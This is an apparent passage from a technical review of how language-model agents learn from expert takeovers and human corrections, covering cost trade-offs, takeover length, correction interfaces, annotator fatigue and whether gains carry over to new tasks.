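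The saving on the terminal benchmark was large partly because further demonstrations helped little there. The initial student solved 11.4% of the tasks, and the best cloned student, trained on about 11,400 demonstrations, solved 13.6%. With short takeovers, the student solved 19.1%, about four more tasks out of 70 than the best cloned student. The demonstrations came from a public data set, but the researchers priced them as if they had bought them, so a developer who can download suitable demonstrations wouldn't save that money.

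The intervals come from resampling the test tasks, so they don't cover the variation between training runs. Ye and colleagues chose the takeover lengths in the table after seeing the test results, which favours takeovers, but they also chose the best cloned student by its test score, which favours cloning.

### How long a takeover should last

On HotpotQA and the terminal benchmark, Ye and colleagues found that two or three expert turns worked about as well as letting the expert finish the task. On ALFWorld, three turns were clearly worse than letting the expert finish, and five may have been slightly worse. The costs below include the initial demonstrations.

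| Benchmark | Turns | Points gained or lost against a full takeover | Cost saved | Points gained against one turn | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | −0.07 (−0.37 to 0.24) | 14.3% | 0.41 (0.07 to 0.75) | 28.6% |
| HotpotQA | 3 | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.33) | 4.2% | 0.51 (0.16 to 0.86) | 43.8% |
| Terminal benchmark | 3 | −0.59 (−6.16 to 4.97) | 21.6% | 7.76 (0.55 to 15.00) | 11.0% |
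| ALFWorld | 3 | −3.82 (−7.00 to −0.75) | About 30% | 0.75 (−2.15 to 3.73) | 18.3% |
| ALFWorld | 5 | −1.77 (−4.57 to 0.93) | 22.0% | 2.80 (−0.47 to 6.16) | 31.3% |

On the terminal benchmark, single-turn takeovers did not improve the student, which stayed at 11.3%. This is not evidence against labelling every turn, because that produces dozens of labels per rollout instead of one.

The number of takeovers was the same at every length, so longer takeovers also produced more training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent learns more from three turns in one place than from single turns in several places at the same total cost. At the prices in the worked example, three turns in a row cost as much as only about 1.4 scattered turns, so three in a row are a reasonable default.

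Longer takeovers give diminishing returns because the expert's later turns increasingly resemble an ordinary demonstration, responding to a situation the expert helped create. Only its first turn responds to a context that the student produced alone. That turn provides a third of the training examples in a three-turn takeover and 5% in a 20-turn takeover.

Training on the expert's late turns may even hurt performance. Ye and colleagues ran full takeovers on failed rollouts, kept the successful ones and cut off their later turns. On HotpotQA, removing everything after the third turn discarded 1.6% of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.34 points (interval 0.02 to 0.66). On ALFWorld, removing everything after the fifth turn discarded 2.2% and raised success by 1.40 points (−0.93 to 3.73). They suspect that the longest takeovers come from an expert that struggled before succeeding,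 so their last turns are poor examples. The evidence is weak, because they tested 12 such cuts and only the HotpotQA gain reported here has an interval that excludes zero.

Cutting expert turns after collection doesn't reduce fees, because the developer has already paid for them. To spend less, the developer has to limit the number of turns before the expert starts, but then usually can't tell whether the takeover would have succeeded. One way to check is to let the student finish the task, as Lyu and colleagues did, and look at the result.

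The replays by He and colleagues also suggest that a few turns are enough. Guiding the student for three turns after a pivotal mistake rescued 62% of the ALFWorld replays, against 58% for two turns. With one recovery turn, their training method took 12% longer than plain GRPO, and with two it took 94% longer, mostly because the second turn requires replaying the environment. These figures leave out the time the expert spent looking for mistakes.

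### Choosing which rollouts to correct

The rule for drawing the takeover turn also affects which tasks the expert works on. Drawing it from a fixed range, as Lauffer and colleagues do, gives long rollouts more takeovers, because short ones often end before the drawn turn. Ye and colleagues give the example of a student whose rollouts last two turns half the time and 100 turns the other half. If the range covers the longest rollout, 98% of takeovers go to the long ones. Ye and colleagues instead let each rollout finish and then pick one of its turns, so every rollout gets one takeover.

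Their rule normally requires restoring every environment, but they describe a shortcut. The software draws a turn between 1 and a maximum T₀ before the student starts. If the student gets that far, the expert takes over immediately. If the student finishes at an earlier turn T, the software draws again from the turns that took place and restores the environment. Each of those turns still has the same chance of being chosen:

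1/T₀ + (T₀ − T)/T₀ × 1/T = 1/T.

A developer who wants to correct only failed rollouts can't use the shortcut, because the student has to finish first. Ye and colleagues compared two filters with full takeovers on all rollouts:

| Filter | Benchmark | Change in score, in points | Expert cost saved | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep successful takeovers | HotpotQA | −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.07) | 0% | 32.5% |
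| Keep successful takeovers | ALFWorld | +1.21 (−1.59 to 4.01) | 0% | 10.8% |
| Query failed rollouts only, and keep successful takeovers | HotpotQA | −0.48 (−0.83 to −0.13) | 30.4% | 56.7% |
| Query failed rollouts only, and keep successful takeovers | ALFWorld | −1.40 (−4.29 to 1.40) | 41.5% | 46.1% |

Querying only failed rollouts saved 30% and 42% of the expert cost. It clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, but by less than half a point, and the loss on ALFWorld could be due to chance. When the late turns were also removed, both students scored within 0.14 points of those trained on all the full takeovers. The saving is larger when the student already succeeds often. This comparison leaves out the terminal benchmark because its training tasks have no automatic check on the outcome.

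The expert also cannot solve some of the tasks that the agent fails. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter web agent with GPT-4o as the expert. When the agent failed, GPT-4o attempted the same task from the beginning. On MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks, 41 of 87 such calls in one run produced nothing usable.

The researchers added a rule that predicts whether calling the expert is worthwhile. It finds earlier failures on similarly worded tasks and calculates how often the expert solved them, giving more weight to closer matches. If this weighted success rate is below a threshold of 0.30 or 0.35, the system skips the call. If there are too few similar cases, it calls the expert.

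Together with training on only the most informative turns, this cut expert calls by an average of 22.6% across four comparisons and the student's training computation by 52.1%. The number of tasks solved rose from 37.5 to 40.5 of 125 in one comparison and fell by two to four in the other three.

The rule was only moderately better than chance at choosing which failures to skip. In a replay of 111 failures, 40 of which the expert could solve, the rule called the expert on 85 and included 35 of the solvable ones. Choosing 85 failures at random would have included about 31. A developer can get part of this benefit by not calling the expert on task types it repeatedly fails.

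### Compute compared with distillation and reinforcement learning

For a team that runs the expert on its own hardware, processor time is a better measure than fees. Ye and colleagues compared three-turn takeovers with on-policy distillation on 128 ALFWorld tasks. The student had 0.6 billion parameters and started at 71.5% in unfamiliar household layouts.

| Training | H100-hours | Success in unfamiliar layouts |
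|---|---|---|
| Three-turn takeovers, including collection and training | 0.67 | 77.2% |
| Distillation, one pass over the tasks | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| Distillation, 12 passes | 9.9 | 72.9% at best |

The 12 passes used about 15 times as many H100-hours as the takeovers but only 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations. Most of the gap is idle time, because each distillation update has to wait for new rollouts, while takeovers can run in large batches before training starts. Better scheduling could narrow the gap without changing the method.

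The scores are less certain than the times. Each method had one training run, and the takeover student's score varied between 73.1% and 77.2% over the last four passes. The takeover student also trained on 64 demonstrations that the distilled student did not receive, although the 0.67 hours include the time spent collecting them.

Reinforcement learning needed more computation than single-turn expert takeovers to reach the same score on HotpotQA. Starting from a cloned student that scored about 46%, takeovers reached 50.4% in 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100s, including the expert's fees converted into rental time. GRPO first passed that score after 1.67 hours, and a variant called Dr. GRPO after 2.09. The comparison only measures the time to reach one modest score, so it doesn't show which method would score higher with a larger budget.

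For the terminal benchmark, Ye and colleagues also trained a student on all 15,209 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on 760 tasks. It scored 16.7%, while the recipe's original developers reported 17.3%. The student trained with short takeovers scored 19.1% without reinforcement learning, but its lead amounts to fewer than two of the 70 test tasks.

### Spending a fixed budget

These experiments support starting with short takeovers, but they don't settle the right length for a new task. Ye and colleagues collected only one round of takeovers, and their students had at most 8 billion parameters. They reconstructed how much input the providers had cached, so the dollar figures are estimates. The students' contexts were also limited to about 33,000 tokens, whereas a long software repair can exceed that, which makes each new takeover more expensive to start. A developer can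 deal with these uncertainties by spending a small part of the budget on a trial:

1. Run about 20 takeovers and record the fresh, cached and output tokens that the provider bills. Add the cost of student rollouts, restored environments and training.
2. Buy enough demonstrations for the student to finish some tasks alone. Choose among its saved versions by running them on held-out tasks. On HotpotQA, choosing the version with the lowest validation loss would have reduced the cloned students' accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points, more than takeovers added.
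3. Let the student attempt the training tasks. If an automatic check exists, send the failures to the expert, and leave out task types that the expert rarely solves.
4. Try takeovers of one, three and five turns and full takeovers, spending the same amount on each. Choose the shortest length that scores about as well as the best. If the budget is too small for this test, start with three turns.
5. Set the chosen limit before the expert begins, and keep the unfinished takeovers.
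6. Spend about half of the remaining money, retrain on demonstrations and takeovers together, and collect the next batch from the improved student. Stop when a batch no longer improves its success on held-out tasks.

Suppose a developer has $500 for expert fees. At the prices used earlier, a 40-turn demonstration that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions costs about $0.35, so 1,000 of them cost $350. The other $150 buys about 2,500 takeovers of three turns or 630 of 20 turns. If 62.3% of the long takeovers pass the tests, about 390 remain for training. If the student solves 36% of its tasks and the developer corrects only failures, the student will need about 3,900 attempts to supply the 2,500 short takeovers. The $500 does not cover the computing time for those attempts.

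## Working with human experts: interfaces, labelling time and fatigue

A correction by a person usually costs far more than one by a model, mostly because of the time the person spends reading. People are still worth paying where no model does the task well, or where the right action depends on an organisation's preferences. In some systems, a person approves or replaces every action. In others, the person only writes advice about recurring mistakes, or watches and steps in at will.

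### UI-TARS-2: approving or replacing each action

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) contains the fullest published description of a human correction system. The agent operates computers and phones the way a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. For the previous version, annotators corrected errors in trajectories that the agent had already finished. ByteDance considered this inefficient, because nobody could step in while the agent was working, and built a live platform instead. It works like this:

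1. The annotator receives a task in a virtual computer or a sealed-off browser, with live video of the screen.
2. At each turn, the latest version of the agent proposes one or more actions, with its reasoning.
3. The annotator accepts a proposal or overrides it by writing better reasoning and a better action. The interface completes commands automatically and marks where on the screen a proposed click would land.
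4. The environment carries out the chosen action, and the annotator sees the result before judging the next proposal.
5. A check sorts the finished data. Good samples go into supervised fine-tuning, and the rest go into an earlier, broader stage of training.
6. ByteDance periodically replaces both the agent and the pool of tasks, so that annotators keep working on the current agent's weaknesses.

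Unlike a DAgger labeller, the annotator can see in step 4 whether the correction worked. If a click opens the wrong menu, the annotator finds out at once and can fix the mistake.

The resulting data are not fully on-policy, although ByteDance calls them strictly on-policy, because the annotator's corrections affect which situations the current agent makes proposals in. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of turns in a 40-turn task. Without an annotator, it makes at least one mistake in 87% of rollouts. If an annotator blocks nine out of ten mistakes before they happen, only 18% of rollouts contain one. The data then include many examples of avoiding mistakes but few of recovering from them. A developer who wants recovery data could tell annotators to let some mistakes through and correct the turns that follow.

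The technical report does not isolate the effect of this data. Its detailed analyses examine reinforcement learning, and none compares live corrections with the same amount of ordinary human demonstration. After the last round of fine-tuning but before the final reinforcement learning, the agent scored 43.0% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, up from 42.5% for the previous version; 64.6% on AndroidWorld, up from 64.2%; and 83.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, up from 75.8%. The base model and the rest of the training data had also changed, so these gains can't be attributed to the platform. ByteDance also doesn't say how many annotators took part, how many hours they worked or what share of proposals they overrode.

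In any live system, annotators also spend time waiting for the model. UI-TARS-2 took an average of 4.0 seconds per turn, or 2.5 seconds in a compressed version that scored about 3 points lower on OSWorld. At those speeds, an annotator would wait 100 to 160 seconds for proposals over a 40-turn task.

### Adding the reasoning that recordings leave out

A recording of a person's mouse and keyboard captures clicks and keystrokes but, like the WebShop demonstrations, not the reasons for them. The agent has to write both its reasoning and its action at each turn, so the recording provides only half of what it has to write.

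Training on recorded screenshots and actions alone works badly. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 human demonstrations on ordinary desktop computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. Models trained only on pairs of screenshots and actions completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write detailed reasoning for each step, including comments on earlier errors. Steps that Claude judged wrong or redundant stayed in the history but were not used as training targets. Their best model reached 45.0% on a revised version of OSWorld, but it also had 72 billion parameters and a different data mixture, so the added reasoning accounts for only part of the increase.

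Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) also adds the reasoning after the person's actions are recorded. A teacher model goes through the recording in order, with the same instructions, history and set of actions that the student will have. At each step, it writes the reasoning and a description of the action without changing the person's click position or typed text. Automatic checks reject the text if it describes an action other than the recorded one or reveals information that only the annotation contains.

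The screenshots can also reveal the correct action. If the recorder captures the screen just before a click, the cursor may already be on the right button, and the student could learn to click wherever the cursor is. Tencent replaces such a screenshot with an earlier frame from the recording.

In a pilot study, ByteDance tried adding reasoning to recorded actions, but abandoned the idea because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. For its large collection of demonstrations, it instead asked people to think aloud while they worked, then used software to transcribe the speech and a language model to tidy it up. Tencent's method differs in that it needs a reason that fits the action and the screen, whether or not the person had it in mind.

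An invented reason is riskier in a correction than in a demonstration, because people often override an agent based on something that is not on the screen, such as a customer's habit of paying late. A teacher model given only the screen contents will generate some other justification, and the student will learn to act on it. A short spoken or typed note at the moment of the override would preserve the real reason and show the developer when the student lacked the information to act correctly.

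### Memento No More: writing hints instead of actions

One person's advice can be more useful if it applies to every instance of a mistake. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) had people write hints for an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B, then trained the agent until it no longer needed the hints. The tasks came from ToolQA, where the agent answers questions by searching databases and documents, and OfficeBench, where it works with email, calendars and spreadsheets.

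In the first round, the hints are general instructions and descriptions of the tools. The model solves the training tasks with these hints in its prompt. A copy of the model then learns to match the original's token probabilities with most of the hints missing. Training removes each section of the hints with a probability of 90%, because removing all of them every time gave worse results.

The next two rounds correct mistakes:

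1. The trained agent attempts the tasks without hints.
2. A person reads failed trajectories and describes a recurring mistake, such as submitting a value without first printing it to check.
3. A language model uses that description to search all the trajectories for the same mistake.
4. The person writes a hint, which the software adds to the end of the agent's context at each turn where the mistake occurred.
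5. The agent chooses again with the hint in view. The next version of the agent trains to make that choice without it.

The expert is the student model with a person's hint added to its prompt. As in SCoRe, the correction replaces the mistake rather than following it, so the student learns to avoid mistakes more than to recover from them.

| | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with all hints in its prompt, untrained | 88.4% | 81.3% |
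| GPT-4o with all hints in its prompt | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained agent without hints, round 1 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Round 2 | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Round 3 | 97.9% | 90.3% |
| Corrective hints written | 32 | 24 |
| Human time for those hints | 10.1 hours | 7.6 hours |

Each finished hint took about 19 minutes of human time. Reading a failed trajectory took 5 minutes, writing the hint took 2, and most of the rest went into writing and checking the description used for the search. The 32 ToolQA hints corrected 167 situations, at 3.6 minutes per situation. The 24 OfficeBench hints corrected 96 situations, at 4.8 minutes per situation.

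The automatic search was very accurate. On ToolQA, it wrongly flagged an average of at most 0.3% of the sound trajectories and missed at most 0.7% of the faulty ones. Models do much worse at finding the decisive error in an unfamiliar failure, as the Who&When results showed. Here, a person had already found and described the mistake, so the model only had to recognise it when it recurred.

The effort figures leave out the time spent on the general hints for the first round. The annotators were AI researchers who knew the tasks, and they had an answer key showing which trajectories had failed. The method suits mistakes that recur in much the same form, because failures with different causes would each need their own 19-minute hint.

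### Web agents that people can interrupt

Ordinary users also produce corrections when they rescue an agent mid-task. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that lets them do this. The agent highlights the part of the page it intends to use and explains why, then acts after five seconds unless the user pauses or rejects the action. The user can then work on the page directly before handing control back. A language model translates the user's clicks and typing into the agent's own action format, so the recording can serve as training data.

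Three of the researchers tested it on 27 web tasks:

| | GPT-4o agent | Llama 3.1 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success, agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success, agent and person together | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Share of steps taken by the person | 15.2% | 47% |

People working without an agent succeeded 89% of the time. Interventions lasted 1.6 steps on average with GPT-4o and 3.6 with the weaker agent. The GPT-4o average is close to the two- and three-turn takeovers that worked well in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The testers had built the system and knew what to look for, so other people might intervene later or less often.

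*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same extension in a larger study, recording 400 trajectories from 20 outside users, half on set tasks and half on tasks the users chose. On the set tasks, users took an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps themselves and spent 24 of 117 seconds acting. On their own tasks, they took 0.9 of 7.0 steps. These averages are inconsistent with the paper's total count of human steps, which is about three times what they imply.

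Users differed in how they intervened, which matters for training. Some rarely intervened. Some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, so their recordings show how the task was completed but give little evidence of whether the agent could have continued. Others made brief corrections early and returned control. If a developer pools these recordings without noting who made them, the long takeovers will come mostly from some people and the short corrections mostly from others.

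Users also intervene when the agent hasn't made a mistake. Some stopped it because it had chosen a brand of toothpaste they didn't want, although they had never named a brand. Training on that correction would teach the student one customer's taste as a general rule. As with the over-informed expert, the student should instead learn to ask for the missing information. Developers should therefore have users label why they intervened, so that preferences can be separated from mistakes.

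Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene, and users rated an agent with such a model 36.8% more useful. An agent could use these predictions to decide when to ask for help, but the model reproduces users' habits. If users tend to miss a certain kind of error, the model will learn not to predict an intervention when that error occurs.

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) relies more on the agent to ask. The user edits and approves a plan before work starts, and can pause the agent or take over its browser at any time. A separate check decides which actions need approval. Its developers marked uploading a file as always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, and scrolling as never irreversible, so it goes ahead. A language model decides case by case whether clicking a button is irreversible. This rule spares the user many pointless questions, but because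 it is based on danger rather than error, a harmless-looking search with the wrong date would pass without review.

In its announcement of the system, Microsoft reported that the agent asked a simulated user for help in 10% of tasks, about 1.1 times on average in those tasks. This rate measures how often the agent asked for help, so it is not comparable with how often people interrupted CowPilot.

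### What attentive people miss

People overlook agents' errors even in short sessions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once during a one-hour session. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the answer wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections, and 10 of 12 price comparisons between annual aquarium passes and daily tickets.

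One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant believed the log. Others complained that the logs were long and repetitive, and one found it hard to catch up after missing a moment.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to count as a meaningful improvement. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because there were only 12 participants, but they give a reason to test a labelling interface on the errors people catch, not only on speed or confidence.

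People in the studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which explains some of the misses. A fluent explanation next to each proposal, as in UI-TARS-2 and CowPilot, might therefore make a bad action easier to accept, but neither project reports testing this.

### The evidence on fatigue

No published study appears to have measured fatigue in people who correct language agents, for example by comparing the first and last hours of a shift. The reasons for concern come from robotics, research on attention, and the habits of people who use coding agents.

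In robotics, *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2017) examined how hard it is for people to provide labels without controlling the robot, as DAgger requires. People's labels could be highly inconsistent when the robot did not respond to them. In simulation, DAgger's advantage over plain demonstrations disappeared when the student was a deep network. The finding about labels concerns the difficulty of the task rather than fatigue, and only some of it applies to language agents. A person correcting text has time to think and does not need a physical feel for the controls, but still gets no feedback if the agent does not act on the label.

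The robotics papers on gating come closer to measuring workload. LazyDAgger's burden formula gives a person's two-hundredth switch of the day the same weight as the first. The ThriftyDAgger study measured workload directly by giving its ten participants a separate concentration task while they supervised the robots. Participants did 58% better on that task with ThriftyDAgger's rule for requesting help than with the next best method. This shows that fewer and better-chosen interruptions leave people more attention for other work, though not how their performance changes over a day.

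Vigilance research measures how performance changes over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a moving pointer for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell noticeably after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

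Reading a software repair is more varied and requires more thought than the task in either experiment. Even so, the second result suggests a problem for any method that works in rounds. As the student improves, its mistakes become rarer, so annotators may miss a larger share of them, even when the annotators aren't tired.

Data from coding agents show users' habits but not how well they judge the agent's work. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9%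 of turns as Anthropic counts them, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which may be sensible when the goal is to get work done. But an annotator who worked this way would leave most turns unread, and the developer couldn't tell which turns the annotator had approved and which they had ignored.

### How fatigue spoils the data

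Tired annotators probably intervene later, so their corrections start several turns after the mistake. These corrections can still be useful if the loss masks the student's turns, but a developer who treats every turn before the intervention as approved will train the student to copy the mistake and everything that followed from it.

Approval by default does more damage, because it removes corrections and adds errors at the same time. Take an invented case in which annotators review 10,000 proposed actions, 500 of them wrong:

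| | Alert annotators | Tired annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong actions they miss | 10% | 50% |
| Corrections collected | 450 | 250 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 50 | 250 |
| Errors among accepted actions | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The tired annotators supply little more than half as many corrections and approve five times as many mistakes, which then enter the data. These are the student's own habitual mistakes, so training on them reinforces the behaviour that the corrections were supposed to change, even though the overall error rate is only 2.6%.

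This also makes Sriraman and colleagues' finding that interaction copes well with a noisy expert less reassuring. Their expert's errors are random, so they tend to cancel out over many labels. An annotator who clicks "accept" without reading approves every error the student makes, and collecting more such labels will not correct those errors.

CowPilot's five-second rule would cause the same problem if someone trained on its recordings without adjustment, because a user who has looked away leaves the same record as one who agrees. An interface for collecting data should record silence separately from approval, and the developer should exclude silent turns from the loss.

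An annotator's labels can be inconsistent even when each is defensible. For example, the annotator may ask for a test script before each edit in the morning and accept untested edits in the afternoon. A student trained on these different answers to similar contexts learns to do each some of the time. Written rules for such choices help because annotators don't have to decide afresh every time.

### Checking the annotators

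Planted errors are the most direct check on an annotator's attention. The developer takes a turn where the right action is known, shows a plausible wrong one as the agent's proposal, and records whether the annotator objects. These items must stay out of the training data. They should also resemble the student's real mistakes, because an annotator can catch an absurd proposal while paying little attention. If an annotator catches 80% of errors, the estimate from a session with 20 planted errors has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the developer needs to combine results over many sessions, separately for early and late in the shift.

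Time per decision is easier to record but harder to interpret, because annotators get quicker both with practice and when they become careless. A falling time is worrying if annotators also catch a smaller share of planted errors, or if they accept long, complicated proposals as quickly as short ones. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the rate should drop as the student improves.

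To test consistency, the same annotator can judge a context again some days later, or a second annotator can judge it independently. Different corrections don't necessarily mean disagreement, since several commands may do the same job. It is safer to compare the judgements of whether the student's action was wrong, and then to run both corrections if the environment allows it.

Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If two annotators each flag 5% of turns at random, they agree on 90.5% of turns without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

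κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In this example it is zero, while perfect agreement gives 1.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates both figures for the steps of an agent's trajectory. A language model can answer the annotation questions first, and the tool records whether each answer came from the model or a person. In a small trial, two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82, but 22 answers are too few to establish the rate, and the trial figures don't measure agreement between people. The record of who answered also shows how often an annotator changes the model's suggestions. For repeated items, the developer should hide the suggestions, or two people may agree only because both followed the same model.

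Shorter sessions and varied tasks are reasonable precautions, but the half-hour limit suggested by Mackworth's experiment is based on people watching a pointer and may not apply to labelling. Developers could find the right limit for their own annotators by planting errors and checking when annotators start to miss them.

### Hours for 1,000 corrections

The following illustration compares full reading with having errors flagged in advance. The numbers are assumptions, except for the reading speed of about 15 seconds per step, which is how long web users in the study by Guo and colleagues needed for each step they took themselves.

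- A failed rollout has 40 turns, so reading all of it takes 10 minutes.
- Writing a correction of about three turns, with reasons, and checking the result takes 4 minutes.
- With a flag, the annotator first reads eight turns around the suspected error, which takes 2 minutes.
- If the flag is wrong, the annotator notices and reads the whole rollout after all.

| Method | Minutes per correction | Hours for 1,000 |
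|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 14 | 233 |
| Flags right half the time | 11 | 183 |
| Flags right 80% of the time | 8 | 133 |
| Flags always right | 6 | 100 |

Flagging saves time as long as more than 20% of the flags are right, since a correct flag saves 8 minutes and a wrong one wastes 2. A model came within two steps of the root cause in a little under half of the CUADebug failures, so the second row is the most realistic for an unfamiliar failure. The rates in the lower rows are more plausible for mistakes that a person has already described, as in Memento No More.

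The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators will notice when a flag is wrong. Some will correct any flagged turn. Labelling time then falls towards 100 hours, but some of the corrections change turns that were fine, while the real mistakes remain. A developer can detect this by planting some wrong flags among the real ones.

The reading speed is probably too fast for difficult work. Annotators in the study by Alakuijala and colleagues needed 5 minutes to read a failed trajectory, although the training rollouts in the first round averaged only about four turns. At more than a minute per turn, reading a 40-turn repair would take over 40 minutes, and 1,000 full readings would take more than 700 hours. If hints could correct situations in such a repair at the rate they did on ToolQA and OfficeBench, 1,000 corrected situations would take only 61 to 79 hours, but longer tasks with more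 varied mistakes would increase that time.

Pay varies even more than speed. OPENCUA's annotators recorded about ten tasks an hour and cost about $20,000 in total, which implies a rate of roughly $9 an hour. At that rate, 233 hours of human work would cost about $2,100, while 1,000 three-turn takeovers by a model would cost about $60 at the prices assumed earlier. Professional programmers would cost many times more than these annotators. Human corrections are therefore easiest to justify when the available models miss a mistake, or when one careful reading produces a description that a model can apply everywhere else.

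## Testing whether corrections carry over to failures nobody corrected

Experts can correct only some of the ways an agent fails. In use, the agent will reach failure states that no correction covered, and a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether it can recover from them. Published tests mostly change the task or its environment but keep the same kinds of failure.

### Four kinds of novelty

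Suppose an expert has taught the yamllint student to stop rereading files and write a script that reproduces the bug. The easiest test of whether this correction carries over is another bug in a code base like those used in training. A harder test is an unfamiliar code base with its own tools and conventions. In either case, the student may stall as it did before, and writing a script that reproduces the bug still works.

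A new kind of failure is harder for the student to handle. For instance, it might edit a file that the build process overwrites, when every correction it trained on dealt with stalling. A mistake may also have no visible effect for many turns. In GPT-5's website task, a change of directory failed at step 2, but this came to light only at step 23. The student can fail to correct such a mistake even when it is of a familiar kind, because by then its cause is far back in the context.

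Some studies test recovery directly. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, start computer-use agents partway through failed attempts. *PALADIN* (2025) and *Bench2Robust* (2026) make an agent's tools fail on purpose. Together with the experiments on household tasks and software repair, they cover the four kinds unevenly:

| What is new | Results that test it |
|---|---|
| The task | Repairs that Li and colleagues kept out of training; new chores in familiar ALFWorld layouts; most of CUA-Recovery |
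| The environment | SWE-bench Verified, after training on other collections; unfamiliar ALFWorld layouts; new tools in *PALADIN*; new domains in *Bench2Robust* |
| The kind of failure | No clear test |
| The delay before the failure shows | Late takeovers in CUA-Recovery |

PivotOPD's large rise in recovery rate belongs in the first row because He and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of household chores.

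### Familiar and unfamiliar layouts

The clearest comparison of old and new surroundings comes from the ALFWorld experiment in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, which set three-turn takeovers against on-policy distillation:

| Training | Familiar layouts | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Distillation, similar computing time | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Distillation, best score in 12 passes | 73.0% | 72.9% |
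| Short takeovers | 82.7% | 77.2% |

Takeovers added 12.9 points in familiar layouts and 5.7 in unfamiliar ones, so a little under half of the gain carried over. The 5.7-point gain is uncertain because the student's score in unfamiliar layouts varied a lot from one pass to the next.

The expert may partly explain the gap. In the paper's main ALFWorld experiments, the expert was trained by reinforcement learning on all of ALFWorld's training tasks. If the same expert supplied these takeovers, it would have been well practiced in the familiar layouts, and its corrections may have included habits that suit them, such as where to look first.

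Even the unfamiliar layouts are a mild test. The rooms and objects are in new places, but the six types of chore and the commands are the same, and most of the ways to fail are presumably the same too.

In software repair, the gain did not obviously shrink on tasks further from the training data. Li and colleagues found that labelling every turn beat cloning for their 8-billion-parameter student by 7 points on held-out tasks from the training collection and by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. For the smaller student, the leads were 2 and 4.4 points. There were only 100 held-out tasks, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate drop in the gain. Ye and colleagues trained command-line students on two collections, one of shell commands and one of bug fixes, and the students still improved clearly on the separate terminal benchmark.

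### Which failures shrink

Both software-repair papers sort the remaining failures by type. Most of their percentages are shares of the unsolved tasks, which makes them easy to misread. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, context overflow became much rarer overall but made up a growing share of the runs without a submission.

Multiplying the shares out gives approximate rates over all 466 tasks for the 4-billion-parameter student:

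| Failure | Untrained | Cloning | Distillation | Labelling every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 30% | 42% | 47% | 45% |
| Wrong file | 9% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Syntax or runtime error | 3% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Turn limit reached | 24% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Context overflow | 14% | 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Repetitive loop | 8% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Cloning alone nearly eliminated the runs that never finished. Wrong files and broken code became more common because the student now submitted a change in almost every task. Compared with cloning, labelling every turn cut each of these two failures by about 4 points, though each drop is only about one and a half times its standard error. Wrong solutions rose by about as much, so some runs that would have ended in the wrong file may have reached the right one but produced a wrong solution.

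The results for the smallest categories are not very reliable. Only about ten of the corrected student's runs ended without a submission. Ten runs would give shares close to multiples of 10%, but the published shares are 57.5%, 22.7% and 19.3%, so they must be based on a different count.

The percentages that Lauffer and colleagues published for their 32-billion-parameter student are consistent enough to turn back into numbers of tasks, out of 500:

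| Outcome | Before | 3,000 demonstrations | 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 156 | 180 | 200 |
| Wrong solution | 114 | 157 | 146 |
| Instructions not followed | 104 | 60 | 59 |
| Wrong file | 7 | 13 | 7 |
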